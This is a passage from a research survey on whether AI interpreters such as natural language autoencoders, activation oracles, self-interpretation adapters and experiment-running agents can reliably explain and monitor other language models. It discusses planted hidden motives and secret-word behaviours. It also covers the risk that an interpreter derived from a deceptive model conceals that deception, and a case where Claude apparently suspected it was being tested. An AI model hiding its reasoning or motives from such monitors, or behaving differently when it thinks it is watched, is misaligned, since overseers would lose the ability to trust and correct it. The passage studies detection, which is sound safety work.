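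Bazzani and Mossing also tried having another model reward accurate claims and penalise false ones. Explanations became more accurate when they did this briefly at the end of training. Using a similar reward throughout training made the explanations vague and hedged, so they were harder to prove wrong but also less useful.

### Silent mathematics

If NLAs could show a model's unspoken reasoning, people could monitor it much as they now read the reasoning that models write out. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, tested this on about 900 competition mathematics problems. They made three open models answer immediately, so any working had to happen silently, and read the NLA's explanation at the last token before the answer. The table gives results for the 123 easiest problems:

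| Content of the explanation | Gemma 27B, right answers | Gemma 27B, wrong answers | Llama 70B, right answers | Llama 70B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out that answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Gives coherent reasoning towards it | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Even the coherent reasoning may not have come from the model. Hu and Greenblatt gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the problem and had it write imitation explanations. The best of ten imitations allowed as good a reconstruction as the real explanation did. The verbaliser might therefore be inferring the problem from the activations and inventing a plausible solution.

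They also varied the price of a can of soup in a problem about how many cans a dollar would buy. For all three models, the average activation across the prices was closer to the real activation than the NLA's reconstruction was. The NLAs were therefore too imprecise to track such details reliably, though Gemma's picked up some of the differences.

The NLA for the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, was nearly useless on this test, while those for the 27- and 70-billion-parameter models performed about equally well. The three models come from different families, so this is weak evidence about the effect of scale. The models may also do little silent reasoning for an NLA to find. The J-lens revealed the unspoken "spider" in Claude, but a single familiar concept is probably easier to recover than a calculation.

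### Self-interpretation from 7 to 72 billion parameters

The clearest test of whether interpreters keep pace with their subjects comes from models that interpret themselves, because the two then grow together. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a small adapter. In its simplest form, the adapter is

f(h) = αh + b,

where h is an activation vector, α is one learned number and b is a learned vector of the same length as h. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that is only 4,097 parameters. The researchers insert f(h) into the question "What is the meaning of …?" and let the model complete the answer.

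The researchers compared sizes using four Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and a more flexible adapter. They recorded activations for prompts such as "Tell me about bananas" and subtracted the average over all topics. Each model then described the activations for a new topic, and the researchers checked whether the right topic was among the 100, out of about 50,000, that best matched the description.

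As a control for general knowledge, each model also described topics given to it by name. Self-interpretation scored below this baseline at every model size, but it improved faster with scale and was still improving at 72 billion parameters. Without a trained adapter, every model scored below 2 percent.

The adapter was also larger in wider models, which could explain some of the gain. But the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models have the same width, so their adapters were the same size, and the larger model still did better on average across the middle layers. At each model's best layer, however, the larger model did worse, with its top match right 32 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model.

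A second comparison used SAE features. The researchers asked a model to write text matching a feature's description, then checked whether the text activated the feature. Text based on the labels used to train the adapter did so about half the time in both an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Using the adapter's own descriptions raised the rate to 59 percent in the smaller model and 70 percent in the larger. The two models had different SAEs, but their similar rates with the training labels suggest that the larger model wasn't simply better at writing the test text.

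Both experiments test concepts that people can already name. They suggest that larger models can report such concepts more easily, but they don't show whether the same is true of unfamiliar concepts.

Finding an unstated concept is also easier if researchers know what to look for. Given the prompt "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", a model may represent Plato internally before it answers "Athens". The trained adapter revealed the unstated name for 91 percent of 500 such prompts, up from 56 percent without training. But the researchers generated 6,400 descriptions per prompt, covering many layers and tokens, and counted a success if any of them contained the name. Among prompts where both the trained and untrained versions succeeded, only about 4 percent of the trained adapter's descriptions contained the name.

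### Asking questions about activations

Unlike an NLA, which selects what to mention, an activation oracle answers a question about a model's activations, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles for four models on about a million examples each in *Activation Oracles* (2025). Training the oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model took 90 GPU-hours, whereas the main stage of training Anthropic's NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took about 576 GPU-hours (a day and a half on 16 GPUs).

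An oracle can use cues in the question to invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change scores by about 10 percent. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. The answer might be correct but would reveal nothing a person couldn't learn by reading the text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) adds that oracles don't indicate how certain they are. It cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

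### Agents that run experiments

An AI agent can test and revise its explanation of another system, unlike a method that produces a single description. MIT's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes agents that form and test hypotheses about other systems, and FIND, a benchmark that scores them against known answers. A later agent, MAIA, can generate and edit images to test what activates a neuron. Atkinson and Feucht explain that it examines the results and then proposes new inputs.

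Agents that run their own experiments address a weakness of OpenAI's 2023 method, which relied on a fixed set of examples. An agent could check whether a neuron detects days of the week by trying "Thursday", the kind of case that exposed one of GPT-4's errors. Goodfire's agents wrote their neuron descriptions through such experiments.

*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes an agent that chooses among tools such as steering and activation patching, then corrects errors in the model it is studying. People would need more confidence in this agent than in one that only writes reports, because a mistaken explanation could lead it to damage the model.

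*Prospects for alignment automation* counts a method as interpretability only if it improves on studying a model's behaviour. Its claims about automation assume AI systems that match a leading lab's scientists on well-defined tasks lasting about a month.

### Must the interpreter be larger than its subject?

Commenters on a 2023 forum post, *New OpenAI Paper*, debated whether interpreting a model requires a larger one. One thought that smarter systems use more sophisticated algorithms, which take proportionally more intelligence to understand. A weaker interpreter might understand each part but miss how the parts fit together.

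Another replied that an interpreter needs some minimum ability, but doesn't necessarily need more to interpret a larger network. Suppose every neuron combines two neurons from the layer below. A neuron in layer 32 is very complicated to describe from scratch, but an interpreter that already understands layer 31 has only one simple step to learn. This works only if the network breaks down into steps that simple. Even then, the number of steps grows with the network.

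The experiments in this section mostly use interpreters that are at least as capable as their subjects:

| Experiment | Interpreter | Subject | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's neuron explanations | GPT-4 and weaker models | GPT-2 XL and other models | Usefulness, and improvement with capability |
| NLAs | A copy of the subject | Claude and open models | Usefulness |
| Self-interpretation | The subject with a small adapter | Qwen-2.5, 7B to 72B | Improvement with capability |
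| Search for a planted motive | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an NLA | A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 | Usefulness |
| NLAs on retrained models | A copy of the original model | The model after retraining | Whether an older model can read its successor |

The last experiment comes closest to testing whether a trusted model can interpret a stronger one. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that researchers had retrained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalisers trained only on the original models named the word at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a natural language autoencoder to describe the difference between the original and retrained models' activations, and recovered the word for most of the models.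 But the retrained models had only learned a new behaviour and were no more capable than the originals, so these results may not carry over to a new generation of models.

An interpreter's similarity to the model it explains may matter more than its size. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that models could explain themselves better than other, more capable models could explain them. This is a problem for the bootstrapping argument, because the most accurate interpreter may be a copy of the model that people don't yet trust.

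One way around this is to have one model translate activations and another judge the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about texts, and found Haiku's judgments generally reliable. A weaker model can therefore check some claims about a stronger one once they are in English, but this test covered only claims about the text, which are the easiest to check.

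A more direct test would be to plant the same hidden behaviours in models of several sizes and have the same weaker interpreter look for them in each. If its success rate fell steeply as the models became more capable, each interpreter in the chain could be only slightly weaker than the model it examines.

### Checking the interpreter

An interpreter made from a deceptive model might help conceal the deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may report honestly even when the original model wouldn't, because training rewards it for including everything in the activation. But Qwen's NLA gave false explanations, which shows that this reward only weakly enforces truth. An interpreter can also miss things without being deceptive. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles whose fine-tuning left them with blind spots for particular concepts.

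Researchers can test an explanation by changing it. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6's explanation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and its equivalents, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then ended its rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

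In another test, the model gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, although the edit did not tell the model to choose an odd number. Šekrst and Geld agree that the altered activations affect the choice but argue that these activations could represent the task instructions rather than a belief about rewards.

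Researchers can also check an AI interpreter by training a model to have a secret or hidden motive, because they then know the right answer. But a behaviour planted this way may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

Explanations can also be much easier to check than to find. Researchers could confirm, without trusting the NLA, that some of Claude's training data contained untranslated answers. In another case, Opus 4.6 ignored a faulty calculator's answer of 492 and reported 491. The NLA suggested that the model had already worked out 491, and an attribution graph supported this.

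*Reverse engineering using interpretability* proposes a much stricter check, which is to rebuild each part of a network to match its description. If the rebuilt network performed as well as the original, the descriptions would have captured most of what matters for that performance. This would be hard for a large model, and some parts may have no simple description.

Explanations should also help people predict what a model will do, but the evidence on this is discouraging. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 experiment on predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. NLAs and several other tools that read activations gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone.

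These checks work best when an interpreter has reported something specific. Checking that it has missed nothing is much harder. In one safety test, the NLA's explanations contained fewer signs that Claude suspected it was being tested than Claude's own written reasoning did, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. At about 500 tokens per explanation, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens, which people would probably need another AI system to read.
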